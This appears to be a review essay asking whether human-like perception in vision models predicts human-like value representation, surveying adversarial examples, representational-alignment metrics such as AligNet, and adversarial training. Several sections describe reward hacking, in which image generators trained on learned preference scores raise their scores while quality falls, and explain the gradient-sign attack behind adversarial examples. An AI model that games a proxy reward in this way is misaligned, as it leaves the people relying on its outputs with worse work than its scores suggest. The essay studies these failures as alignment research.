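# Does human-like perception in vision models predict human-like representation of values?

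## The question and the ideas it rests on

Vision models are neural networks that take in pictures and output labels, descriptions or scores. Researchers have spent more than a decade comparing how these models and people process pictures. Recently, they have also begun using the comparison to ask whether a model that perceives the world as people do also represents what people value in a human-like way, or could learn to.

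The older failure concerns image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that adding a hardly perceptible pattern to a picture could make a network mislabel it. The researchers found the pattern by searching for the change that most increased the network's error. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) then computed such a pattern in a single step for GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time. The label changed from "panda" to "gibbon", according to the caption in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). No pixel value changed by more than about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image file can record, and a person sees the same panda in both versions.

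The other failure occurs in image generators. PickScore is a model that scores generated images, and it was trained on people's choices between images. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 further to raise that score, and the average rose from 21.70 to 22.82. But when human evaluators compared pairs of images on quality (fidelity, coherent structure, no distortions), they ranked the further-trained generator below the original. In *AutoRubric-T2I*, Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) give an example where the error is easy to see. They trained a generator on a similar score, HPSv3, and asked it for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. It added a person they hadn't requested, and the image still scored high.

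Both the classifier and the score had learned from examples to imitate people, and both did so fairly well on ordinary pictures. They failed on pictures found by search, which was done by an attacker in the panda's case and by a training procedure in the generator's. Goodfellow and colleagues compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village, a façade that holds up on naturally occurring data but collapses on inputs that almost never occur naturally.

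Newer systems have the same weakness. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) altered pictures too slightly for people to notice and made current models that describe pictures in words report things that were not there. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) fitted a preference score to about five million human votes in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. When they trained an image generator on that score alone, the score kept rising after the pictures had begun to get worse.

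Some researchers present adversarial examples in vision as a small version of the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to act as people intend. In both cases, people try to give a machine a function that they can apply but cannot write down, and tests on typical cases miss failures that can be found by searching for them. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini presented the history of adversarial machine learning to alignment researchers as a cautionary tale.

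### Representations, scores and search

Before giving an answer, a neural network turns a picture into long lists of numbers, roughly one list per layer. Each list is a representation, which can be thought of as a point in a space where the network treats nearby points similarly. Researchers can't read a matching list out of a person's head, so they check whether things that lie close together in the model's space also seem similar to people. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "representational alignment" for the extent to which the internal representations of two systems agree.

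The panda example already casts doubt on that kind of comparison. Engineers had come to use the distance between a network's features for two pictures as a measure of how different the pictures look to a person. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that this measure must be flawed if the network puts two pictures that people can't tell apart into completely different classes.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err, usually with a change people barely notice. A deliberate change can affect a model far more than random noise of the same size. In a simple model that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, random noise pushes some terms up and others down, and the pushes mostly cancel. An attacker who knows the weights can raise each value where its weight is positive and lower it where its weight is negative, so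 that every change adds to the total. With n pixel values, changes of size ε and weights of average size m, the total shifts by ε × m × n.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. With ε at 0.007 and m at 0.01 (a made-up figure), the total moves by more than 10, although no single value changes visibly. For a deep network, the attacker uses the gradient instead of the weights. The gradient shows how fast the network's error would grow if each pixel value rose, and the attack adds ε times the sign of each gradient entry to the matching pixel value. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the whole phenomenon to this nearly linear adding-up.

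People train a reward model on human preferences to score outputs, and the score then serves as a training target. In the usual method, as Kao and colleagues describe it, someone sees two pictures made for the same prompt and picks one. The model gives each picture a score r and estimates the probability of that choice as σ(r of the chosen picture − r of the rejected one). Training adjusts the model to make the probabilities of the choices people made as high as possible across the data. The function σ turns a difference of 0 into 50 per cent, 1 into 73 per cent and 3 into 95 per cent. Because the formula uses only differences, adding 100 to every score for a given prompt doesn't change the fit. A score therefore has no natural zero, and people cannot read it as an amount of quality.

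Optimization against such a score is a loop. In the set-up of Mao and colleagues, the generator makes 16 pictures for a prompt and the reward model scores them. Each score is compared with the group's average, and an update to the generator makes the above-average pictures more likely next time. Over many rounds, the generator drifts towards whatever scores well. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that gradient-based search produces image classifiers and can then also find the inputs on which they go wrong. The same applies to reward models.

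The attacker in the panda example stays within ε of a real photograph, so that the altered image fools the classifier without changing what a person sees. A generator in training has no such limit and can produce any image its parameters allow, including ones with garish colours or extra people. Adversarial robustness means staying accurate under alterations up to a stated size. It doesn't cover larger ones, so even a perfectly robust reward model might have plenty left to exploit.

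The exploitable gap is the difference between a learned score and the human judgment it stands for, measured on the inputs an optimizer finds. Those inputs need separate treatment because searching for high scores tends to select inputs that the score overrates. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 pictures of identical quality, and each picture's score equals its true quality plus a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. The average error across the pictures is close to zero, but the top-scoring picture, which the optimizer favours, has an error of about 3.2 points.

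Real errors have patterns, which is worse because a generator can learn them. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) shows two pictures of a bird above a pair of scissors. The clean picture gets 0.2795 on HPS, another preference score, while the one with visible defects gets 0.2988. Training on HPS would push a generator that can make both pictures towards the defective one. This is called reward hacking, where the score rises but the quality it stands for does not. Mao and colleagues also saw errors in the other direction, with good reference pictures getting low scores, but training for a higher score would not push a generator towards those pictures.

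### The argument in three links

The hope that human-like vision might help with any of this rests on three claims.

1. Training a vision model for robustness makes its visual features more human-like.
2. A model with human-like perception also has a human-like representation of values, or learns one more easily.
3. A human-like representation of values leaves a smaller exploitable gap.

An ordinary classifier can use any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that people cannot make sense of. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) summarizes one account of adversarial examples, in which attacks work by altering exactly those patterns. Adversarial training, which trains a model on the worst small alteration of each input instead of on the input itself, makes such patterns useless as predictors. The patterns the model still uses should then be closer to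 the ones people use. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed early on that a network's weights looked more interpretable after this kind of training, but that observation is far from a measurement of human likeness.

*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) gives the clearest statement of the step from perception to values. Wynn and colleagues argue that sharing someone's representation of the world should make it easier to understand what that person values. They imagine a household robot that is penalized for stealing candy. If the robot represents stealing candy as similar to the other things its owner considers harmful, it can learn to avoid them all from that one penalty, and the owner need not wait for it to try each one. They call this similarity "helpful (although not sufficient)". However, they used written descriptions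 of actions, so their argument is about similarity of concepts, and extending it to models that start from pixels would need further support.

The claim about the exploitable gap has a more tentative origin. Researchers at the nonprofit FAR.AI point out in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that training a system against a learned reward model rewards it for exploiting that model. They doubt that a sufficiently capable model would have representations as good as a person's and so be no easier to fool. It is also disputed whether a score has to withstand deliberate attack at all.

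Each of these links can hold while the others fail. Even if robustness makes visual features more human-like, a classifier that represents shapes and textures just as people do might label a scene "handshake" and encode nothing about whether the handshake seals a fair deal or a swindle. A language model that has never processed a picture might also learn from text alone how people group and judge actions. Its representation of values would then be human-like without any contribution from perception.

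The exploitable gap can also vary independently of how human-like the representation is. A reward score is a function of the representation that people fit to a limited number of votes. If the voters happened to like saturated colours, the score can come to depend on saturation even when the representation is human-like. The gap may also stay small when the representation is not human-like, for example because the training run was short or a penalty kept the generator close to where it started. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn more generally that higher representational alignment does not always bring better-aligned behaviour.

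### Four things called a value representation

The phrase "value representation" can refer to at least four things. Honesty is a convenient example for distinguishing them, and it is one of the ten aspects of human values on which Wynn and colleagues collected people's ratings of actions.

One meaning of "human-like representation of values" is the ability to predict human ratings. For example, given a description of a seller who told the buyer about a leak in the roof, a model predicts how people will rate the honesty of that act. This is a real skill and fairly easy to test, but con artists have it too, because they need to know what will seem honest to other people.

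Another is the geometry of relations among values, and among the actions people judge by them, such as whether a bluff at poker is more like a joke or perjury, or whether honesty is closer to fairness than to courage. Wynn and colleagues collected judgments of similarity separately from judgments of value, and they were right to, because the distance between two actions doesn't show which is better. If an honesty scale is reversed, so that fraud gets the highest score and candour the lowest, the distance between any two actions doesn't change. A model with the reversed scale could therefore agree with people perfectly about which actions are alike.

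A model also has preferences that steer its own behaviour. The test for honesty is whether the model tells the truth when a lie would finish the task sooner. Neither accurate predictions of human ratings nor a human-like geometry can show that it would, because a model could use both to lie more convincingly.

Finally, the score used as a training target is a single number for each answer. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that a utility function, which assigns every outcome one number, loses much of the structure of human values by projecting a hierarchy onto a single dimension. For example, a blunt insult and a tactful evasion might both get six out of ten for honesty, but the score would not show the quite different reasons for each rating. The score also inherits the raters' limits. If they could not check the facts, they will have given points for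 a candid tone, and optimizing for the score will produce that tone.

It is easy to shift from one of these meanings to another in the three-link argument. If human-like perception helps with any of them, it most plausibly helps with prediction and geometry, since both depend on how a model groups things. The exploitable gap is a property of the score. A model's later behavior depends on its steering preferences, which the score shapes only through training, via whichever outputs scored highest.

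## How the likeness of human and model representations is measured

Many claims that a model has human-like perception are based on a score for how well its pattern of similarities agrees with people's. These claims therefore depend heavily on how researchers calculate the score and what it covers.

### From judgments to a score

The first step is to choose the items to compare. Much of this work uses THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, each named by an ordinary English noun. It includes objects such as knives and candelabras but not acts such as threats and apologies, so a score on THINGS measures how a model groups objects. The procedure doesn't require photographs, and Wynn and colleagues used a similar one to collect similarity judgments of described actions.

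People then judge how similar the items are. They can rate pairs, for instance from 0 for "not similar at all" to 10 for "very similar", but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of items. With 360 photographs, there are 64,620 pairs. People can also drag pictures around a screen until similar ones lie close together, which gives similarity judgments for many pairs at once. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one most different from the other two. Researchers count the remaining two as the most similar pair. This task uses no ratings, so it doesn't matter whether one person's 7 means the same as another's.

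The 1,854 objects in THINGS make about 1.06 billion possible triplets. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) reports that Hebart and colleagues, who ran the task, had collected 1.46 million answers from 5,301 online workers by 2020. That is enough for about one triplet in 700. Some triplets, such as cat, dog and candelabra, are easier than others, such as knife, table and candelabra. To measure how much people disagree, Hebart's team gathered 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets, and concluded that no model could match more than about 67.2 per cent of individual answers, a limit called the noise ceiling. Random guessing gets a third right, so a model that scores 50 per cent is about halfway between chance and the noise ceiling.

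To measure the model's representations, researchers run the same pictures through the network and record the activations at one layer. The choice of layer affects the measured likeness. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* found the best match near the end of the network, but *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* reports that models trained on images with captions matched people best in their middle layers. Researchers often report whichever layer does best, which slightly overstates the match.

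The usual measure of how alike two lists of activations are is cosine similarity:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Cosine similarity is calculated by multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry, adding up the results, and dividing by the product of the lists' lengths as vectors. For (4, 3) and (3, 4), this gives 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling every number in one list doesn't change the result, because it depends only on their directions.

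For the odd-one-out task, researchers compute the three cosines in a triplet, take the pair with the highest one, and call the remaining picture the model's choice. The score follows directly:

odd-one-out accuracy = triplets where the model's choice matches the person's / all triplets

Representational similarity analysis uses the full set of pairs instead. Researchers list the human similarity of every pair, list the model's similarity of every pair, and correlate the two lists. They usually compare ranks, since a rating of 7 out of 10 and a cosine of 0.96 aren't on the same scale. With n pairs and no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

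ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a pair's rank in one list and its rank in the other.

Four pictures, of a dog, a horse, a cart and a canoe, make six pairs. Here are made-up ranks for people and for two models, with 1 for the most similar pair.

| Pair | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, horse | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| cart, canoe | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| horse, cart | 3 | 3 | 2 |
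| dog, cart | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| dog, canoe | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| horse, canoe | 6 | 5 | 5 |

Each model is off by one rank on four of the six pairs, so the squared rank differences sum to 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/210 = 0.886 for both. But their odd-one-out answers differ. Model A gives the human answer on all four possible triplets, while Model B gets one wrong, choosing the canoe from horse, cart and canoe when people choose the horse.

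With more pictures, the correlation can stay high despite much worse mistakes about a single one. A thousand pictures make 499,500 pairs, and any one picture appears in only 999 of them. If a model matched people perfectly except that its similarities for one picture were random, ρ would still be about 0.998. The correlation also doesn't cover the pictures that an optimizer finds, because they are not in the set.

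### Size, data and training objective

In 2022, Muttenthaler and colleagues used these measures on a wide range of existing networks to find out what makes a model score well. Being good at recognizing objects barely helped. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of naming what a photograph shows, had a correlation of only 0.099 with odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS. Larger networks did no better than smaller ones, and architecture made essentially no difference.

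The training objective affected how closely models matched human judgments. The same network design, ResNet-50, got quite different scores when trained with different objectives. Among models that learn without labels, SimCLR and MoCo-v2 learn to bring two views of the same picture together and to push different pictures apart. They came closer to human judgments than Barlow Twins, SwAV and VICReg, which only bring matching views together, even though those three did better on ImageNet.

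Models also generally came closer to people when they were trained on captioned images or on photo collections larger and more varied than ImageNet. EcoSet's makers designed it to bring models closer to human perception, but models trained on it scored lower than models trained on ImageNet. The same broad pattern held in two other data sets, for which people had arranged pictures on a screen.

The researchers also tried a more lenient test, in which they first fitted a linear transformation of each model's activations to human odd-one-out answers. Each new coordinate was a weighted sum of the old ones. They then scored the result on pictures they had held back. The best models reached 60 to 61.5 per cent. These included models trained on 400 million to 6.6 billion images, which all did about equally well, so the researchers doubted that more data would close the remaining gap.

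A good score after such a transformation means that the information can be extracted from the representation, not that the model relies on it. This may be good enough for a reward model, since people fit the reward score on top of the representation anyway. But they fit it to votes about quality rather than judgments of similarity, and the two may not pick out the same information.

The averages also hide large differences between concepts. The networks grouped animals and food much as people do, but matched people poorly on sports-related and royal objects. Before the transformation, models trained on captioned images were among the worst on vehicles, although they generally did well on other concepts.

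### Fine-tuning a model towards human judgments

Researchers can also train for the score directly. In *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, Lampinen and Greff (2025) give an example of the mistakes they and their colleagues wanted to remove. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely more on superficial features such as background colour and texture.

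Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues described the AligNet method in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (*Nature*, 2025). THINGS has too few pictures for retraining a large model, which would overfit them and lose much of what it could do before. The researchers therefore first made a teacher model from SigLIP-So400m, which had learned to match images with captions. They kept its weights fixed and fitted a linear transformation of its activations to the human answers, which raised its accuracy on THINGS from 44.2 to 61.7 per cent.

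They then had the teacher label ten million triplets of ImageNet photographs. Each label gives the probability, for each of the three pairs, that it is the most similar. A pair with similarity S has a probability of exp(S) divided by the sum of exp(S) over all three pairs. For example, similarities of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. They trained other models, the students, to reproduce these probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights. The probabilities carry more information than a bare choice because they also show which triplets are close calls.

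To test the students, the researchers collected new odd-one-out judgments from 473 people, a data set they call Levels. Coarse-grained triplets contain three quite different kinds of thing, fine-grained triplets contain three pictures from one category, and class-boundary triplets contain two pictures from one category and one from another. The preprint of *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) lists the scores for each model, and the table gives three of them, in per cent. ViT-B is an ordinary ImageNet classifier, DINOv2 learned from images without labels, and SigLIP here is a smaller relative of the teacher. "Copying only" means that the student learned from a version of the teacher that had not been fitted to human judgments.

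| Test | Model | Before | Copying only | Full AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS | ViT-B | 34.9 | 47.5 | 60.5 |
| THINGS | DINOv2 | 51.2 | 49.5 | 62.1 |
| THINGS | SigLIP | 43.2 | 46.4 | 62.5 |
| Levels, coarse | ViT-B | 36.1 | 56.2 | 67.7 |
| Levels, coarse | DINOv2 | 57.4 | 49.4 | 68.6 |
| Levels, coarse | SigLIP | 46.9 | 51.7 | 68.5 |

The classifier started barely above chance and ended close to the ceiling. About half of its gain on THINGS, and well over half of its gain on coarse triplets, also appears when it only copies a stronger model (middle column). DINOv2 gives clearer evidence that the human data helps, because copying alone made it worse.

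The scores near 68 per cent are higher than the 61.9 per cent reported for agreement between people. The human figure measures how often participants agreed with the majority of the others who had judged the same triplet, while the model scores measure agreement with the majority of all participants. Individuals stray from the typical answer, so a model that has learned that answer can match it more often than they do without being more human-like than people are.

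The models also improved on judgments not used in training. The classifier's rank correlation with people's on-screen arrangement of 118 photographs rose from 0.06 to 0.75. Muttenthaler and colleagues also measured the correlation between a model's uncertainty about a triplet and the time people took to judge it. For coarse triplets, this rose from close to zero before fine-tuning to about 0.5 after it. Agreement with people on fine-grained triplets improved less. DINOv2 went from 57.7 to 62.2 per cent, and its predecessor DINOv1, which had been the closest to people, didn't improve.

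AligNet shows that fine-tuning an existing model can bring it much closer to human similarity judgments, and the fine-tuned models also did better on several tests of generalization and robustness. The teacher model imitates pooled human answers, so the work provides less information about whose judgments the models match. The researchers acknowledge that representations may vary between individuals and cultures. They also point out that human judgment has flaws that might be better left out of a technical system.

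### Asking the model for its judgments

If a model can discuss pictures, researchers can ask it the same question they would ask a human participant, without analyzing its activations. This is often the only option with commercial models, whose makers don't release the activations. However, it measures something slightly different, because the model's answer also depends on how it processes the question.

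The AligNet team asked two of Google's models which of three images was least similar to the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the majority human answer on 61.3 per cent of coarse-grained triplets, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so on 55.0 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the majority more often than the vision models did before fine-tuning, but less often than all of them did afterwards.

In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) had several such models rate the similarity of all 64,620 pairs of 360 rock photographs on a scale from 1 to 9. When the researchers averaged the ratings over the 30 types of rock, most models agreed strongly with people. For individual pairs the agreement was only modest, possibly because most pairs had ratings from just one or two people. Whatever the reason, the study shows strong agreement only for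 types of rock.

Sanders and colleagues had another reason to distrust a single correlation. A person and a model might judge rocks by the same dimensions, such as lightness, grain size and shininess, but weight them differently, so their ratings could correlate poorly. The researchers therefore reduced each set of ratings to a map in which distance stands for dissimilarity, rotated and stretched the model's map to fit the human one, and compared the two dimension by dimension. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.93 for lightness but only 0.32 for red versus green hue. When they allowed its map ten dimensions instead of eight, the correlation for hue rose to 0.80, because the model's colour information was spread over dimensions that the smaller map left out.

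Sanders and colleagues then used the maps to predict how people would sort rocks into categories after some training. Maps from GPT-4o and Llama 4 predicted this better than a map made from people's own similarity ratings. They suggest that the models capture a "denoised" version of human perception. That is plausible because the human ratings were so sparse, but this also made the human map a rather weak baseline.

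A model can match the average of people's judgments without matching any one person's. Ogg, Bose and colleagues (2024), in *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, had models rate pairs of words and pairs of images. In some runs, the models played participants with different surnames and titles. GPT-4o came closest to the human average, but no model reproduced the differences between people, and none agreed more than moderately with any individual. This may be a minor limitation for perception, but it could be most of the problem for values, where people's disagreements are more than noise.

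More recent findings are similar. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026), E, Du and colleagues tuned models that handle both images and text towards 66 dimensions that earlier researchers had extracted from 4.70 million odd-one-out judgments. The tuned models matched human similarity judgments better and remained competitive on standard tests. *Aligned Machine* (2026) compares people with embedding models, which turn images or texts into lists of numbers for tasks such as search, and finds only moderate agreement. Among the models that handle both, agreement was highest when people compared images with images and lowest when they compared texts with texts. Within a model family, agreement depended more on the kind of comparison than on the model tested.

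### Similarity depends on the comparison

These measures all treat the similarity of two things as fixed. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) traces the objection to this view to Nelson Goodman, who in 1972 attacked the idea that there is one thing that makes objects alike, and to Amos Tversky, who in 1977 rejected the picture of similarity as distance in a space. Tversky's evidence was that people's similarity judgments shift with context and aren't always symmetric. For example, someone might readily call a hospital "like a prison" but hesitate to call a prison "like a hospital". Cosine similarity can't represent this asymmetry, because cos(x, y) always equals cos(y, x).

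The form of the question can matter for the same reason. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025), which draws on 35,000 triplet judgments from each of 77 language models, describes the odd-one-out question as equivalent to asking which of two items is more like a reference item. In a fixed space, the same distances determine the answers to both questions. But the reference-item question compares only two of the three pairs, so chance is one half instead of one third, and it gives one item a special role that may change what people attend to.

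Born and colleagues built context into the calculation. In one of their examples, the three pictures show a dog, a horse-drawn cart and a canoe. A model with fixed similarities leaves out the dog, since the other two are vehicles. With a picture of a deer as context, people leave out the canoe, since the other two contain animals. To capture this, the researchers scale each list of activations to length 1 and compute

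similarity of x and y in context c = xᵀ A(c) y

where A(c) is a grid of numbers that a small network computes from the context picture. If A(c) has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the result is plain cosine similarity. Other values strengthen some directions in the space and weaken others, so that a deer can make "contains an animal" count for more. This raised odd-one-out accuracy by up to 15 per cent over a version without context, and it helped AligNet's models as well as ordinary ones.

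The size of that gain partly reflects how the data were produced. The original participants saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it. Born and colleagues made triplets from the two chosen pictures and one of the rest, which they counted as the odd one out. The deer was the central picture, so a model that isn't shown it lacks the picture that participants compared the others with. The example still illustrates Goodman's point well enough. The formula cannot represent asymmetry, because it gives the same answer when x and y are swapped.

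Some of the older approach still holds. As Born and colleagues note, the psychologist Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that distances in a space can predict human judgments very well if the dimensions are weighted differently in different contexts. Representational alignment therefore has to be alignment for some purpose, and the purpose matters a great deal for values. For example, a surgeon's cut should be close to a mugger's when the context is injury, but far from it when the context is consent.

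### Metrics that disagree

Similarity judgments are one of many ways to measure how human-like a vision model is. Researchers also check whether a model makes mistakes on the same images as people, whether it goes by shape or texture when the two conflict, whether it relies on the same parts of an image as people do, and how well its activations predict recordings from primate brains. If all these measures reflected one underlying quality, a model that did well on one would tend to do well on the others.

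Different metrics of how human-like a model's perception is mostly don't agree. *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) compared 69 metrics across 80 models and found an average correlation of only 0.198. A model could rank as highly human-like on one metric and among the worst on another. In a smaller set of 42 models, odd-one-out scores correlated more strongly with measures of V1, the first visual area of the cortex, than with other measures of behaviour. The overlap between the image regions that models and people rely on had no significant correlation with any other metric. Ahlert and colleagues conclude that, if the metrics are sound, likeness to human perception has several dimensions. But some of the metrics may not be sound, and low correlations alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

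Averaging the metrics doesn't solve this. The Brain-Score benchmark takes the mean of a model's score on brain recordings and its score on behaviour. The behaviour scores vary more, so they explain 95 per cent of the variation in the overall score, while the brain-recording scores explain 33 per cent. The top two models overall ranked 71st and 75th on the brain recordings. When Ahlert and colleagues averaged each model's ranks instead of its scores, the new order correlated at 0.47 with the old one. Any claim that human-like models are also more robust, or better at anything else, therefore depends on which metric is used to measure human-likeness.

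A high similarity score also doesn't mean that people can understand what the model has learned. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six vision models using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features, each ideally standing for one concept. Participants saw pictures that strongly activated a feature, with the responsible regions marked. They then clicked where they expected the feature in a new picture, or described it in words. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

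A model's agreement with people on fine-grained similarity, such as which of two butterflies looks more like a third, did not predict how well participants located a feature. The correlations were −0.41 on one data set and 0.20 on another, and neither was significant. Agreement on coarse similarity, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, correlated with participants' performance at 0.84 on THINGS and 0.71 on the coarse part of Levels, but only the THINGS correlation was significant.

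Six models are very few for this kind of analysis, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of fine-grained similarity. In the example with the dog and the canoe, which also had six entries, swapping two pairs of neighbours lowered a perfect correlation to 0.886. Fine-grained similarity may also have had little room to explain differences between the models, since Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) report in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* that fine-grained agreement was high in all the models they tested. The result for coarse similarity fits with what AligNet changes, but Colin and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning a model in that way makes its features easier to understand.

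Participants' confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood the features. When they described features in words, they gave their highest confidence ratings for DINOv2's features. But DINOv2 ranked last of the six models when people had to click where a feature would appear, and also last in how similarly different people described the same feature.

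## What adversarial training does to visual features

AligNet makes a model more human-like by training it on people's similarity judgments. Adversarial training uses no such judgments, only labelled images altered to make the model misclassify them, so it is rather surprising that it also seems to push a model towards features that are meaningful to people.

### The training objective

Ordinary training searches for weights θ that keep a model's average loss low. The loss L(x, y; θ) is a number that grows as the model's answer for picture x departs from the correct label y. Adversarial training instead keeps the loss low on the worst version of each picture that an attacker can make. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write the objective as

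min over θ of E [ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

E is the average over the training pictures, δ is the alteration added to a picture, and Δ is the set of allowed alterations, usually all those up to size ε. The limit can apply to the change in each pixel value (the L∞ norm) or to the length of the whole alteration, the square root of the sum of its squared entries (the L2 norm).

Each training step starts by adding a small random alteration to every picture in a labelled batch. The program then runs the gradient attack from the panda example in a few rounds of smaller changes, trimming the total alteration whenever it exceeds ε. It updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures, using the original labels. Each update changes the model slightly, so the program has to search for new alterations at every step. With three rounds of search, a step needs about four gradient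 computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

Adversarial training depends on human perception in the choice of Δ, the set of allowed alterations. By keeping the original label, the trainer assumes that no alteration in Δ changes what the picture shows. This assumption is safe for tiny changes to pixels but much harder to justify for larger changes.

### Why the features change

Tsipras and colleagues explain the effect with an artificial task. Each input has a label of +1 or −1, both equally likely. One strong feature equals the label 95 per cent of the time and its opposite otherwise. There are also many weak features, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean slightly on the label's side of zero.

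Suppose there are 10,000 independent weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1. Each one has the right sign only about 51 per cent of the time. Averaging them divides the standard deviation by 100, so the average has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The average has the wrong sign only when it falls more than three standard deviations below its mean, so it is right about 99.9 per cent of the time. Ordinary training will favour that average, because the strong feature alone is right only 95 per cent of the time.

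An attacker who can move every feature by up to 0.06 can shift the mean of each weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03, and their average then points to the wrong label about 99.9 per cent of the time. The same attack can only move the strong feature from 1 to 0.94, which doesn't change its sign. To be right 95 per cent of the time with or without the attack, a model has to give up the weak features and use the strong one alone.

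Combining the features more cleverly can't avoid this. The strong feature is wrong in 5 per cent of ordinary inputs, and a model with 99 per cent accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of those. In the rest, it must follow the weak features against the strong one. But an attacked input whose strong feature is correct looks just like an ordinary input from the opposite class whose strong feature is wrong, so the model will misclassify at least four-fifths of these attacked inputs. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19 per cent. For a model with 96 per cent ordinary accuracy, the limit is 76 per cent.

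Real data shows some of the same pattern. When Tsipras and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten fives from sevens, ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, and adversarial training dropped the least correlated ones. Ordinary training also produced a robust classifier when they used only the pixels that correlated well with the label.

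The artificial task doesn't show that adversarial training favors the features people use, though. Adversarial training would keep the strong feature whether it was the outline of a dog or a large watermark that one photographer puts on pictures of dogs. Tsipras and colleagues connect robustness to human vision by adding the premise that people don't change their answers when pixel values shift slightly. They infer that a model that is also insensitive to those shifts should be closer to human vision.

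### Gradients and pictures that people can recognize

Early evidence that adversarial training changes visual features came from pictures of input gradients. A network's input gradient has one entry for each pixel value, so researchers can display it as an image. For ordinary networks, the image looks like noise. Tsipras and colleagues found that for adversarially trained networks, it follows edges and other features that people would also notice, with no processing beyond rescaling and clipping. Researchers now call such gradients perceptually aligned.

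Following the gradient a long way gives a more striking result. Tsipras and colleagues changed a photograph to raise the model's loss, with an L2 limit of 40 instead of the 1 used in training. This produced a noisy version of the same photograph on an ordinary network, but on a robust network it often produced something that looked like an animal of another class. They rightly called these experiments exploratory, since the evidence came from looking at examples.

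Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) measured human recognition directly in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A model metamer is a picture that produces nearly the same activations as a natural photograph at some stage of a network but can otherwise differ from it. The researchers start from white noise and adjust the pixels until the activations match. The activations at all later stages then match too, so the network gives both pictures the same label. If the network discards only the information that human vision discards, people should also see the same kind of object in both.

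A metamer can show that a network doesn't respond to a difference that is obvious to people. Adversarial examples show the opposite problem, where a network responds to a difference that people ignore. Adversarial training removes some of those responses, but Feather and colleagues had no strong reason to expect that it would also help with the problem metamers show.

About 20 people took part in each experiment and sorted pictures into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6 per cent of the time. With ordinary networks, recognition fell from stage to stage and was close to chance at the end, where many metamers looked like noise. Neither learning without labels nor training on restyled pictures, which makes a network rely more on shape than on texture, helped much. Adversarial training helped in all five vision networks tested, but training with random changes of the same size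 did not.

Feather and colleagues tested whether adversarial training makes metamers more recognizable merely by removing fine-grained noise. They made smoother metamers for an ordinary network, and people recognized these more often than the unsmoothed ones, but still less often than those from an adversarially trained network. Adversarial training also made metamers more recognizable in most tests with networks that recognize spoken words, where listeners chose from 793 words.

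Even so, late-stage metamers from the adversarially trained networks remained less recognizable than natural pictures, and a 16-way choice overstates how recognizable they are, because people can beat chance with badly distorted images. More robust networks also didn't reliably produce more recognizable metamers. Across 26 vision networks, robustness and recognizability had a correlation of 0.73, but this mostly reflected the gap between networks with and without adversarial training. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant, though 25 networks are too few to rule out a moderate relation. Two other networks were about equally robust for reasons other than adversarial training, yet people recognized the metamers of one much better than those of the other. Something about adversarial training seems to make metamers more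 recognizable, but it may not be the robustness itself.

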